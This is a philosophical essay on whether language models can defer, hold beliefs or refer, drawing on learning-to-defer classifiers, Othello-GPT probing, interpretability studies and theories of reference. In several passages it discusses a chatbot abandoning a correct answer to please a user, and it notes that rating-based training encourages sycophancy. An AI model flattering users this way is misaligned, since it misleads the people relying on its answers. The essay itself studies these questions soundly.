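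A technician calibrating a kitchen scale puts a certified one-kilogram weight on it, sees that it reads 1.02, and turns a screw until it reads 1.00. From then on, the scale's readings depend partly on that weight. If the weight had been slightly too heavy, they would be slightly too low. The technician defers to the weight, but the scale does not, because nothing in the scale marks the weight as more reliable than a bag of flour, and she would have had to adjust it in the same way to match a faulty weight.

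A ship's navigation computer is a harder case. It estimates the ship's position from speed and heading, and corrects this estimate when a satellite fix arrives. Suppose that its own estimate is 100 metres east of a buoy, with a typical error of 3 metres, and the fix is 110 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. A standard method gives the fix the weight

own error² / (own error² + fix error²) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

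so the new estimate is 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 metres. If the fix had a typical error of 9 metres, its weight would be 9/90, or 0.1, and the estimate would move only to 101 metres. More advanced versions also learn the size of the errors from how well past fixes have matched later ones.

On the functional account, the navigation computer defers to the satellite system, and does so sensibly. The obvious objection is that this makes deference far too common, because almost any device that combines two sensors would qualify. The account allows recipients that have no opinions, just as Hauswald's definition allows sources that have none, such as the tree rings in Bell's complaint.

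One reply is to accept the result and say that deference comes in degrees, with navigation computers near the bottom of the scale. Another is to insist on the second condition, that the system registers what the source *holds or says*. The navigation computer takes in a position and an error, and it would treat them the same way whether they came from a satellite or a depth sounder. It cannot represent that someone thinks the ship is at 110 metres and may be wrong. That requires representing a view as someone else's, which is much more than tracking a quantity.

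Freiman (2024), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, similarly distinguishes beliefs people form by reading an instrument's signs and indicators from beliefs they form through testimony, which gives them propositions in natural language. Freiman thinks beliefs acquired from chatbots fit neither category, because they come from sentences but not from a human speaker, and proposes calling them technology-based beliefs. A chatbot that reads "I think it is B" also receives a sentence, so it can represent the claim as the user's opinion, though it may not do so.

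Some evidence suggests that language models respond to more than a source's label. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), experimenters told pairs of models which of the two had higher status, then had them discuss their disagreements. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, deferred to the more capable GPT-4.1-nano at rates of 74 to 78 per cent, whether it had high or low status. Giving GPT-4.1-nano low status did not make it defer more than usual. One interpretation in the paper is that the models implicitly represent how capable they are relative to each other. If so, they would be weighting judgements by reliability, as the functional account requires. But the same rates would result if GPT-3.5-turbo gave way easily to any partner, so stronger evidence would also show it holding firm against a weaker one.

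### Classifiers that learn to defer

Engineers use "defer" as a technical term for systems that pass some of their cases to a human expert. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the method of learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Suppose that a hospital wants a program to label skin lesions as harmless or suspicious, with a dermatologist available for some of them. The method works as follows:

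1. The developers collect past cases. For each one they have the image, the correct label and the label that the dermatologist gave.
2. They train two components together. One predicts a label, and the other decides whether to keep the case or hand it over.
3. Training penalises mistakes. A case that the program keeps costs 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right. A case that it hands over costs 1 if the dermatologist's label is wrong, plus a fixed amount for the dermatologist's time.
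4. When a new image arrives, the program in effect compares the two expected costs and chooses the lower one.

The best possible rule is to hand a case over when

program's expected error > expert's expected error + cost of asking

Suppose that, for a certain kind of lesion, the program estimates its own error rate at 30 per cent and the dermatologist's at 20 per cent, and that the time spent on each consultation counts as 0.05 of a mistake. The program hands the case over because 0.30 is more than 0.20 + 0.05. In 1,000 such cases, the program would make 300 mistakes if it kept them all. If it handed them all over, the dermatologist would make 200, and the time spent would count as another 50.

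An older approach was to hand over every case in which the program's confidence fell below a fixed level, whoever the expert was. Its decisions differ from those of the newer approach when the expert finds the same cases difficult. If the dermatologist were also wrong 30 per cent of the time, the expected loss from handing over would be 0.35, so the program should keep the case although it is no more confident than before. Training the two components together also lets the program concentrate on cases where the expert is weak.

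The penalties in step 3 jump between whole numbers, which makes it hard to minimise them directly by small adjustments to a network's weights. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag avoid this problem by treating "hand over" as an extra label alongside "harmless" and "suspicious". In each training case the program gets credit for the correct label, and also for "hand over" if the expert was right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this method leads to the best possible rule.

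Later researchers have worked on how such programs represent the expert. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick showed in 2022 that Mozannar and Sontag's method can give poor estimates of how likely the expert is to be right, and proposed a version that estimates this more accurately. Dharmesh Tailor and colleagues, in *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), trained programs that can adjust to a new expert using a small sample of that expert's earlier decisions.

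These programs do well on the third condition of deference, because they treat the source as more or less reliable depending on the kind of case. Whether they meet the first condition is arguable, since they have a probability for each label, which may or may not count as a stance. But they fail the second and fourth conditions, because they hand the case over before the dermatologist has said anything. A program that gave "suspicious" a probability of 0.3 beforehand still does afterwards, whatever the dermatologist decides. They also fail the fifth condition, because the dermatologist's answer doesn't affect what they go on to infer.

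Learning to defer is therefore closer to practical deference, because the program lets someone else settle the case. It differs from obeying an order because the program hands over the decision based on the expert's accuracy. But Dorst and colleagues require handing over every decision, and the program hands over only a single choice of label, under a given penalty for deferring.

A small change would bring the program much closer to epistemic deference. It could receive the dermatologist's answer and combine it with its own probability, as in the earlier calculation that led from 0.3 to 0.63. This is sound if the program and the dermatologist tend to make their mistakes independently. The program could then use the new figure to decide, for example, how soon the patient should come back. Whether this would be full deference or only what the navigation computer does again depends on whether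 the program's probability is anything like a credence.

### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

Bell suggests keeping the concepts as they are and changing how we use them. He assumes that current AI systems lack genuine mental states, though he grants that some philosophers disagree. He proposes reasoning about such a system through a model, as scientists do. The model is an imagined human testifier, and terms such as "testimony" apply literally only to that imagined person.

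Following the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, Bell sets conditions for applying a conclusion about the model to the AI system. The two must resemble each other in observable ways, those similarities must produce or underlie the feature of interest, and no known difference between them may interfere. When human experts give conflicting advice, for example, one chooses between them by looking at their track records, whether other experts agree, and signs of bias. These matter because they bear on who is likely to be right. When two AI systems give conflicting advice, their track records bear on which is likely to be right in the same way, whether or not the systems believe anything.

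Bell also allows adjustments to the model. We might think about an AI system that talks to patients in a flat tone by imagining a nurse without the usual emotional responses. Bell is concerned with machines as sources, but the same approach could work for a machine that defers. We might predict what a chatbot will do after a user pushes back by imagining an adviser who is anxious to please and forgets every conversation after it ends. Saying that the chatbot "defers" would then mean that the imagined adviser defers and that the chatbot is similar enough to the adviser for the purpose, so step 4 of the presupposition argument would not apply.

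The weakness of the approach is that it cannot show whether the chatbot's view has changed. Bell concedes that this kind of modelling is probably the wrong method for questions about a system's internal constitution, because people and AI systems differ so much in that respect. He leaves open that language models may have states similar enough to beliefs for the method to apply to them. But finding out would require examining the models' internals, and the evidence would then come from that examination rather than from the analogy.

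### What one would have to show

The accounts call for different evidence about the chatbot that first answered "A" and then "B":

- If deference requires belief, one must show that the chatbot had a state about which city is the capital, that this state worked as a belief does, and that the user's opinion changed it.
- If acceptance is enough, one must show that the chatbot went on to use "Sydney is the capital" as a premise, and that it did so because it took the user to be a reliable source and not merely to oblige.
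- On the functional account, one must find a state that tracks the answer and show that it moves further for a geographer than for someone guessing. To exclude the navigation computer, one must also show that the chatbot represents the claim as the user's.
- For as-if modelling, it is enough that the comparison with a deferring person predicts the chatbot's answers better than a simpler rule, such as that it repeats the last letter mentioned.

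The first three require that something in the chatbot be about Sydney, and not just about which words tend to follow which.

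## Whether a model's states and words are about anything

To believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a chatbot needs a state that is about Sydney. Philosophers call what a state represents its content. A chatbot whose states had no content could still produce the letter "B", but it could not be wrong about Australia, because none of its states would be about Australia.

The usual reason for doubting that a language model's states and words are about anything is that it learns from text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this doubt in 1990 about an older kind of AI, which followed explicit rules for rearranging symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his thought experiment, in which something that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads only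 to more strings, so it might learn which strings go together, but never that one of them means "horse". A Chinese reader could understand what it wrote, but the meaning would come from the reader. Harnad called the question of how symbols could have a meaning of their own the symbol grounding problem. Language models process vectors, which are lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version the vector grounding problem.

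In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this doubt with a story, which Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) summarise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns well enough to imitate one of them. It has never seen a tree, but it knows what people tend to write around the word "tree". Then one islander invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will be lost, because it has never connected any word with a thing.

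The argument is partly a forecast that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. That forecast looks weaker than it did in 2020, because chatbots can now discuss gadgets that their users have just made up, though they have read about far more gadgets than the octopus has. The doubt about meaning is separate, because passing every test of conversation would not show that a system does more than manipulate symbols.

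Giving the model a camera would not obviously solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. It would link the word "dog" with barking and with how dogs look. But like a language model, it would only have learned to continue records that other beings produced while dealing with the world. Cojocariu (2026), who argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the problem remains unsolved, agrees with them that it concerns how a representation connects to things in the world, and that a link to other senses or other words is not enough.

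Some defenders of content in language models reply that a model's inner states represent things in the world. Others argue that its words inherit their reference from earlier speakers, as people's words often do.

### What makes a state represent something

Smoke carries information about fire, because a fire is more likely where there is smoke than where there is none. But smoke does not represent fire until someone uses it as a sign. Philosophers who try to explain representation in physical terms therefore start from information and add further conditions:

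- The information condition is that the state makes it more likely that what it represents is so. If R is the state and X is what it represents, P(X | R) > P(X).
- The use condition is that the system's behaviour depends on the state, so that changing the state would change the behaviour in a fitting way.
- The structural condition is that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
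- The selection condition is that evolution, learning or a similar process kept the state because it carried the information.

Theories differ in which of these they require and how strictly. The philosopher Fred Dretske, for instance, held that a state R carries the information that X only if the probability of X given R is 1, under suitable background conditions.

The information and use conditions do not account for error. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a nerve cell that fires when a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. If the cell represented whatever made it fire, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never misrepresent anything. The selection condition solves this problem. Suppose the cell exists because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies. Its function is then to detect flies, and when it fires at a bee, it misrepresents the bee as a fly. Beliefs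 can be false, so a theory that makes error impossible cannot explain their content. An adequate theory must allow the chatbot to have a state that represents Sydney as the capital when the capital is Canberra.

Some researchers hope to get further with structure alone, since text contains so much of it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts, and that models probably capture important aspects of it. "Perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful even though no such machine exists. But one structure can fit many things. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point to a circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on. It has the same pattern as the word "and", but it may just be part of an electrical panel.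 Coelho Mollo and Millière think a word's role may be enough for "and", which doesn't refer to anything, but they hold that for "Sydney" structure can contribute to content only together with the other conditions.

Researchers can test several of these conditions in a language model. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammatical number. A model should continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is", not "are". Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the verb changes too.

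Researchers can also use probes and interventions to test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly uses "are" with a singular subject, and a probe of its internal state classifies the subject as plural. If changing only this feature to singular makes the model write "is", the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject. This reasoning works only if the state's function is to track the subject's number, which neither the probe nor the intervention can establish.

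### A small model that learned Othello

Grammar is a feature of text, so a model can represent it without representing anything outside language. The best-known attempt to show that a model represents something more is from 2023, when Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The records were lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without the rules or a picture of the board, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

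The experimenters then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this did not yet show that the model kept track of the board. The activations might have preserved only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from those moves.

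To address this worry, the experimenters altered the activations so that a particular square would count as, say, white instead of black. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, so the predictions could not have come from memorised training games.

Othello-GPT therefore does well on information and use. The layout of its activations also corresponds to the layout of the board, and the model's success depends on that correspondence. Information about where the discs are helps predict the next move, so training plausibly selected these states because they tracked the discs.

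In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that the Othello model works out its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Millière and Buckner add that the rules sometimes conflict and that the model combines them into a prediction that is usually right. This is stronger evidence against the idea that the model grasps the game as a whole than against the idea that some of its states stand for squares. A driver who knows a town only as a long list of turns still has beliefs about its streets, though she may get lost when one is closed. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested language models on navigation as well as Othello, and found that models that did well on the usual tests varied in how coherently they represented the game or the map.

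It is also debatable whether the model represents a board at all. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, since they allow some sequences of moves and forbid others. The model may therefore have learned only the grammar of a notation. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that pieces and positions belong to a game, not to language. But even if they are right, the rules of a game settle every question within it, while no set of rules settles the facts about Sydney.

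### Evidence from full-scale models

Later studies looked at models trained only on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) probed Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, as it processed the names of places and events. From the activations they could estimate where a city or landmark lies and when an event took place, and they found single units that responded to position or to date. However, a probe's success is evidence only that the activations contain this information, which the model might never use.

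Studies from 2025 come closer to showing that models use their internal representations. Goldstein and Levinstein report on work by Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, turned particular inputs into outputs. When it wrote verse, the model activated candidate rhymes before it began the line that would end with one. It also answered some factual questions by combining facts that it stored separately. For example, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas requires the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

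The same researchers found that many of the same internal features were active when the model processed a given concept in English, French or Chinese, and that separate parts of the network expressed the result in a particular language. This is some evidence against the objection that a model registers only which words tend to follow which, because a state that plays the same part in three languages is not tied to the words of any one of them. The state might still be tied to a pattern that runs through texts in all three.

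Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Unlike a probe, which finds only the feature it was trained to find, this method can turn up information that nobody was looking for. Goldstein and Levinstein think such methods partly ease the worry that probes find features the model never uses. An intervention is still the more direct way to check whether the model uses a feature.

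The results on larger models are mixed. Some models that had learned that A is B could not say that B is A, which is odd if they had represented the fact itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) finds evidence that models can form compact circuits connecting facts that they would otherwise have to memorise. But it also finds that, unlike human minds, they run many different kinds of mechanism in parallel. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that where models fail such tests, the representations may be present but very complex and dependent on context. If so, a state about Sydney found in one experiment might play no part when the question is worded differently.

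### Whether training selects for states about the world

The selection condition is the most disputed, because no probe can settle whether it is met. The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that next-token prediction could give a model's states the function of representing anything outside language. Success at that task depends only on which token comes next, so a state that training kept because it helped predict tokens would seem to have the function of tracking tokens. Butlin thought chatbots were stronger candidates, because they may have tasks that concern the world.

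Coelho Mollo and Millière base their reply on later training. Raters look for truth, among other things, in a chatbot's answers, so training on their rankings preserves the internal states that help produce true answers. An answer's truth depends on the world, not on which words usually come next. So a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital has failed at something it was trained to do, and a state that led it to that answer has misrepresented Australia. This holds however often the model fails, just as animals' alarm states are about predators even though the animals regularly flee from predators that aren't there.

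Pretraining and later training can reward different answers when many people are mistaken. If most web pages named Sydney as Australia's capital, pretraining would reward a model for predicting "Sydney", whereas a rater who knew better would reward "Canberra". But a rater who shared the mistake would also reward "Sydney". One could therefore argue that later training selects for states that track what raters will approve of, which would also fit the earlier finding that training on ratings encourages sycophancy. The reply is strongest for questions whose answers raters can check.

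Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object that models produce what seems to be meaningful text even before any human has rated their answers, so an account that depends on ratings overstates the difference they make. Coelho Mollo and Millière do allow some exceptions. A prompt with worked examples can set a task whose success depends on the world, such as giving the colour code for "cyan", though whatever the model learns from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends. Pretraining alone may also suffice in a closed domain such as Othello.

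Goldstein and Levinstein defend pretraining more broadly by comparing it to evolution. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, but it gave toads cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects, because toads that catch flies do better. Similarly, a model may become better at predicting text about cities by keeping track of where the cities are. This seems a good answer to the claim that training on tokens can select *only* for states about tokens. It does not settle whether a given state tracks the city or what people write about it, since pretraining rewards both equally when the writers are right. When the writers are wrong, training for truth can reward tracking the city over tracking what they write.

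In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have states with content and still have no mind or understanding. A commenter replied that engineers also tune the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers until they guide behaviour successfully, so on this account controllers have content too. One can accept that result, as with McCarthy's thermostat, if content is only part of what belief requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's content is partly alien, tracking features of the world that matter for prediction but match no human concept. A state that researchers label "capital of Australia" might respond to something slightly different, and experiments might not reveal the difference for a long time.

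### Borrowing a word's reference

Even if none of the chatbot's states were about Sydney, its word "Sydney" might still refer to the city. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recommends asking whether models meet the conditions that philosophers have set for meaningful language, rather than those for mental content.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Luke, a student, knows of the mathematician Peano only from a sentence claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, he says something false about Peano. But if a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his text would be true.

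Kripke proposes instead that a name refers through its history. Someone gives a person a name, others pick it up, and each new speaker inherits the reference from the previous one. Luke's use of "Peano" traces back through earlier speakers to Peano, however little Luke knows about him.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of things. In his example, as in the earlier one of the spruce and the larch, speakers who cannot tell elms from beeches still refer to the right kind of tree, because they use each word for whatever the experts use it for. Putnam also imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there and people here would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been talking about different substances.

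Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to beliefs. In his best-known example, a man thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about a condition he had defined himself. If he had lived in a community that also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, the same inner history would have given him a different belief. If Burge is right, semantic deference can affect what a person believes as well as what their words mean.

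Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. They contrast Luke with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form his sentence. The tracks are not about Peano, because the ants have no connection with people who use the name. A language model is connected to such people through the text it learns from, which was written by people whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano. The model need not know that history any more than Luke does. Bender and Koller object that a model has access only to form. On this view, their objection overlooks the history that connects those forms to things.

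To make this plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen of text that he can answer by thinking. If Izzy learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he had joined their linguistic community and that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The case is persuasive that someone isolated from the world can still refer to things in it, but it is less persuasive about models, because Izzy is human and readers will assume that he wants to get out and means what he writes.

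Mandelkern and Linzen say that whether models' words refer depends entirely on whether models belong to the linguistic community, and they do not claim to have proved that the words do refer. They also leave aside the separate question of whether the model itself refers to anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related criticism that the appeal to history explains how a model's words may be connected to earlier human uses but leaves much about their reference undescribed.

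### Whether borrowing takes an intention

Kripke held that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person he got it from. If he hears of Napoleon and decides to give that name to his pet aardvark, he isn't using it to refer to Napoleon.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention may be necessary, as long as it is undemanding. A child can refer to people by name without having thought about reference or linguistic communities, and has at most an implicit intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could have this kind of intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

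Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that what language models write is meaningless. They reason that words have meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that models lack the right kind of intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false. So her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more sensible interpretation. Hattangadi and Schoubye then generalise that any string of sounds or letters could have meant anything, and that speakers' intentions determine which conventions apply when someone utters it. "There is something in the boot" may be about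 a car in Britain, but in Canada it is about footwear.

Hattangadi and Schoubye support the second premise with facts about how models work. A model gives "bat" the same number whether it stands for an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so they argue that nothing in the model could determine which one it means. A model also cannot detect that its input is language, since the same kind of network can learn to process proteins or brain scans. And it learns only which tokens occur together.

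The point about "bat" is wrong about current models. The number is the same only at the input. Attention then takes the context into account, as it did for "it" and "the class", so "bat" soon has different activations in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This matters because Hattangadi and Schoubye require little for an implicit intention. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal explains her choice of word. If a model has one state for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and the first causes it to write "bat", it seems to have something similar. They could object that both states are about tokens rather than bats, but then the premise about intentions depends on the earlier dispute over inner states and adds no separate reason to doubt that models have content.

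Others have tried to do without the intention. Millière and Buckner describe three proposals:

- Koch argues that a model's design can do the work of the intention. Developers build models to carry on the patterns in human text, and this keeps later uses in line with earlier ones, which was the purpose of Kripke's condition.
- Pepp rejects the condition altogether. On this view mechanical repetition can pass on a reference, as involuntary uses of a name and the speech of young children suggest.
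- Borg holds that a model's words have their ordinary meaning because of their history in the linguistic community, though the model has no original thoughts of its own for them to express.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's words could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. The copy's meaning is derivative, because it comes from what the biographer wrote. A language model also produces new sentences, and their meaning needs a further explanation. Lederman and Mahowald compare the model with a program that picks words at random from a library. If the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word is a meaningful copy, but the sentence means nothing because the words were combined by accident. A language model's sentences make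 sense because the sentences it learned from made sense, and if it had learned from gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Its new sentences can therefore inherit meaning too.

Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier has this ability only because it preserves what the author meant, and that a model preserves no particular author's meaning. They think readers supply the meaning instead. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, the reader assumes the chatbot means the animals, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. This pretence that the chatbot means something can lead to knowledge, which explains why meaningless output is so useful.

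They also raise a problem for Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's proposal that a name used by a system refers to the main source of the information the system received under that name. If a famous boxer were the main source of what a model had learned under the name "Muhammad", the proposal would imply that the model was talking about the boxer when it told a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to any view on which the training data alone determine what a name refers to, but it is weaker against a view that also takes the conversation into account, since the customer's own name will be in the model's context.

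### Names that a model makes up

The aardvark case can also arise with a chatbot. If a user writes "Let's call my aardvark Napoleon", the chatbot will use the name for the aardvark from then on. Continuity with past usage cannot explain this, because the chatbot has departed from it. The name can still be traced to the user, however, and Lederman and Mahowald look for cases in which the model itself seems to introduce a name.

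Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the French Revolution and the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it is very unlikely that anyone had ever used it for him before, so the model cannot have inherited the reference from earlier uses of the name. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts and then talks about them, so the things named are new as well as the names. Lederman and Mahowald did not test how reliably models can do this, but asked what would follow if they can.

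They consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference:

- The raters in later training are not essential, if a model that has had no such training can also do the task.
- The developers may have intended the model's words to refer, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures. But then the same model would produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless ones if another team built it to measure the probability of sentences.
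- The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had happened to generate the prompt.
- The reader may supply the reference, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising answer. It has trouble explaining why a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand means nothing, since a reader could understand that sentence equally well.

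They think the simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation would predict what the model writes about her and how it would answer further questions. They argue that anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism should count this predictive success as evidence of an intention. Pepp suggests a less demanding explanation, that the model may have a particular object "in mind" in some basic way that does not require propositional attitudes.

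Another explanation needs neither. The new name might stand for whoever fits the facts given about Marion Starlight, since those facts use old words, such as "Committee of Public Safety", that have an inherited reference. Researchers could test this by rerunning the answer many times from the end of its first sentence. If the later facts always fitted Robespierre, the model would seem to have settled on him from the start. If they sometimes fitted Danton, the name would seem to have had no definite reference until the description was nearly complete. An intervention would be more informative. Suppose researchers found a state that represented Robespierre before the model had written anything specific to him. If replacing it with one for Danton changed the facts that followed, the model would have had someone in particular in mind, in at least Pepp's sense.

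### A circle in the appeal to semantic deference

Semantic deference looked like a way to give a model content without first showing that it has a mind. Kripke's condition threatens to make this circular:

1. The chatbot's word "Sydney" refers to Sydney because the chatbot defers to English speakers about what the word refers to.
2. To defer in this way, it must intend to use the word as they do.
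3. An intention is a propositional attitude, and it has content of its own.
4. So the chatbot must already have an attitude with content before it can borrow any.

If the second step is right, semantic deference cannot be used to show that a system without attitudes has content. At most, it could show how a system that already has some content acquires more. People do not face this difficulty, or not in the same form, because they can perceive and want things before they learn any names.

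Koch, Pepp and Borg avoid the circle by rejecting the second step, but they establish less as a result. A library book contains many meaningful sentences about Sydney, but it has no beliefs about the city and cannot defer to anyone about it. If a model's words get their meaning in the same way, the model might also lack beliefs and be unable to defer. Burge's example suggests how one could establish more, since other people's use of the word "arthritis" helped make the patient's belief about arthritis. But the patient already had a belief. For the chatbot, one would first have to find a state that works enough like one.

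Another response is to accept the second step and look for an independent source of the intention's content. There may be one, because the intention to use "Sydney" as others do is about a word and the people who use it, not the city. A language model has never encountered a city, but it has encountered an enormous number of words, and its training directly rewards it for tracking how people use them. So even on Butlin's strict view of what next-token prediction selects for, a model could have states about the use of the word "Sydney". It would also need to be disposed to conform to that use, and to mark cases such as the aardvark as exceptions. Whether such a disposition amounts to an intention is again a question about attitudes, but the model would not need a prior grasp of Sydney to have the disposition.

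Interpretationists hold that a model intends to use "Sydney" as others do, and has beliefs about the city, if attributing the intention and the beliefs together makes the best sense of what it does. They therefore reject the demand that content come first.

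## Ascribing beliefs on the basis of behaviour

People usually work out what a colleague believes from what she says and does, not by examining her brain. Interpretationists hold that having a belief consists in behaving in ways that make the most sense given that belief and suitable desires. On this view, a chatbot could have beliefs about Sydney whatever its internal states were like.

### Solving for belief and desire together

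A single action rarely reveals a belief, because what someone does also depends on what she wants. Suppose that a woman takes an umbrella to work. She may be nearly sure that it will rain, or she may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. If p is her credence in rain, w is how much she would mind getting wet, and c is how much she minds carrying the umbrella, it makes sense for her to take it when

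p × w > c

It makes sense for someone to carry an umbrella if her credence in rain is 0.9 and she minds getting wet twice as much as carrying it, or if her credence is 0.1 and she minds getting wet twenty times as much.

A second choice narrows the possibilities. If she likes money as much as anyone but turns down an even-money bet that it will rain, her credence in rain is probably below 0.5. If so, she must mind getting wet more than twice as much as she minds carrying the umbrella. Each further choice gives the interpreter another constraint on the two unknowns, her credence and her preferences.

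The philosopher Robert Stalnaker built this dependence into his definitions of belief and desire, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote. On his account, someone desires P if she tends to do what would make P true, supposing her beliefs are correct. She believes P if she tends to do what would get her what she wants, supposing P and the rest of her beliefs are correct. Each definition refers to the other state, so one cannot attribute a belief without attributing desires.

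Almost any behaviour fits some strange combination of beliefs and desires, so interpretationists need further constraints. Donald Davidson considered how to interpret a speaker whose language one does not know, which requires working out what her words mean as well as what she believes. He held that one must take most of her beliefs to be true, because one can identify a mistake only against a background of agreement. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. One of his principles was that we should ascribe to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have had given his evidence. Lewis also thought that beliefs were inner states with a certain causal role, so for him interpretation shows which of these states a person has.

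Dennett uses predictive success to constrain which beliefs can be ascribed to a system. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes the three "stances" that Dennett thought one could take towards a system. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, one credits it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. On Dennett's view, the system really has those beliefs and desires if the intentional stance allows one to predict a great deal that one could not feasibly predict from the other two. However, one should not attribute more specific beliefs than the predictions require.

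A chatbot's switch from A to B is as ambiguous as the umbrella example. The chatbot may now believe that Sydney is the capital and want to answer correctly, or it may still believe that Canberra is and want to please the user. Telling these apart requires a task in which acting on a false belief would give the user a bad result. Suppose the user then asks for a hotel near the foreign embassies, without naming a city. If the chatbot picks one in Canberra, it has probably kept its view. If it picks one in Sydney, it may have changed its view, or it may care more about the user's approval now than about spoiling the trip later. Deciding between these would require seeing more of its choices.

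### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists also look to behaviour, but their account needs no interpreter. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever her neurons are like. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them and to think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. The believer might keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings, or wear them herself to put off a suitor.

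Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that recoils at an advertisement for the dungarees, would buy them only as a joke, and in every other way reacts like a person who finds them hideous. Its internal workings are as different from ours as they could be, but most of us would say that it believes the dungarees are hideous. We would not say so of a creature that had an inner architecture like ours but none of these reactions.

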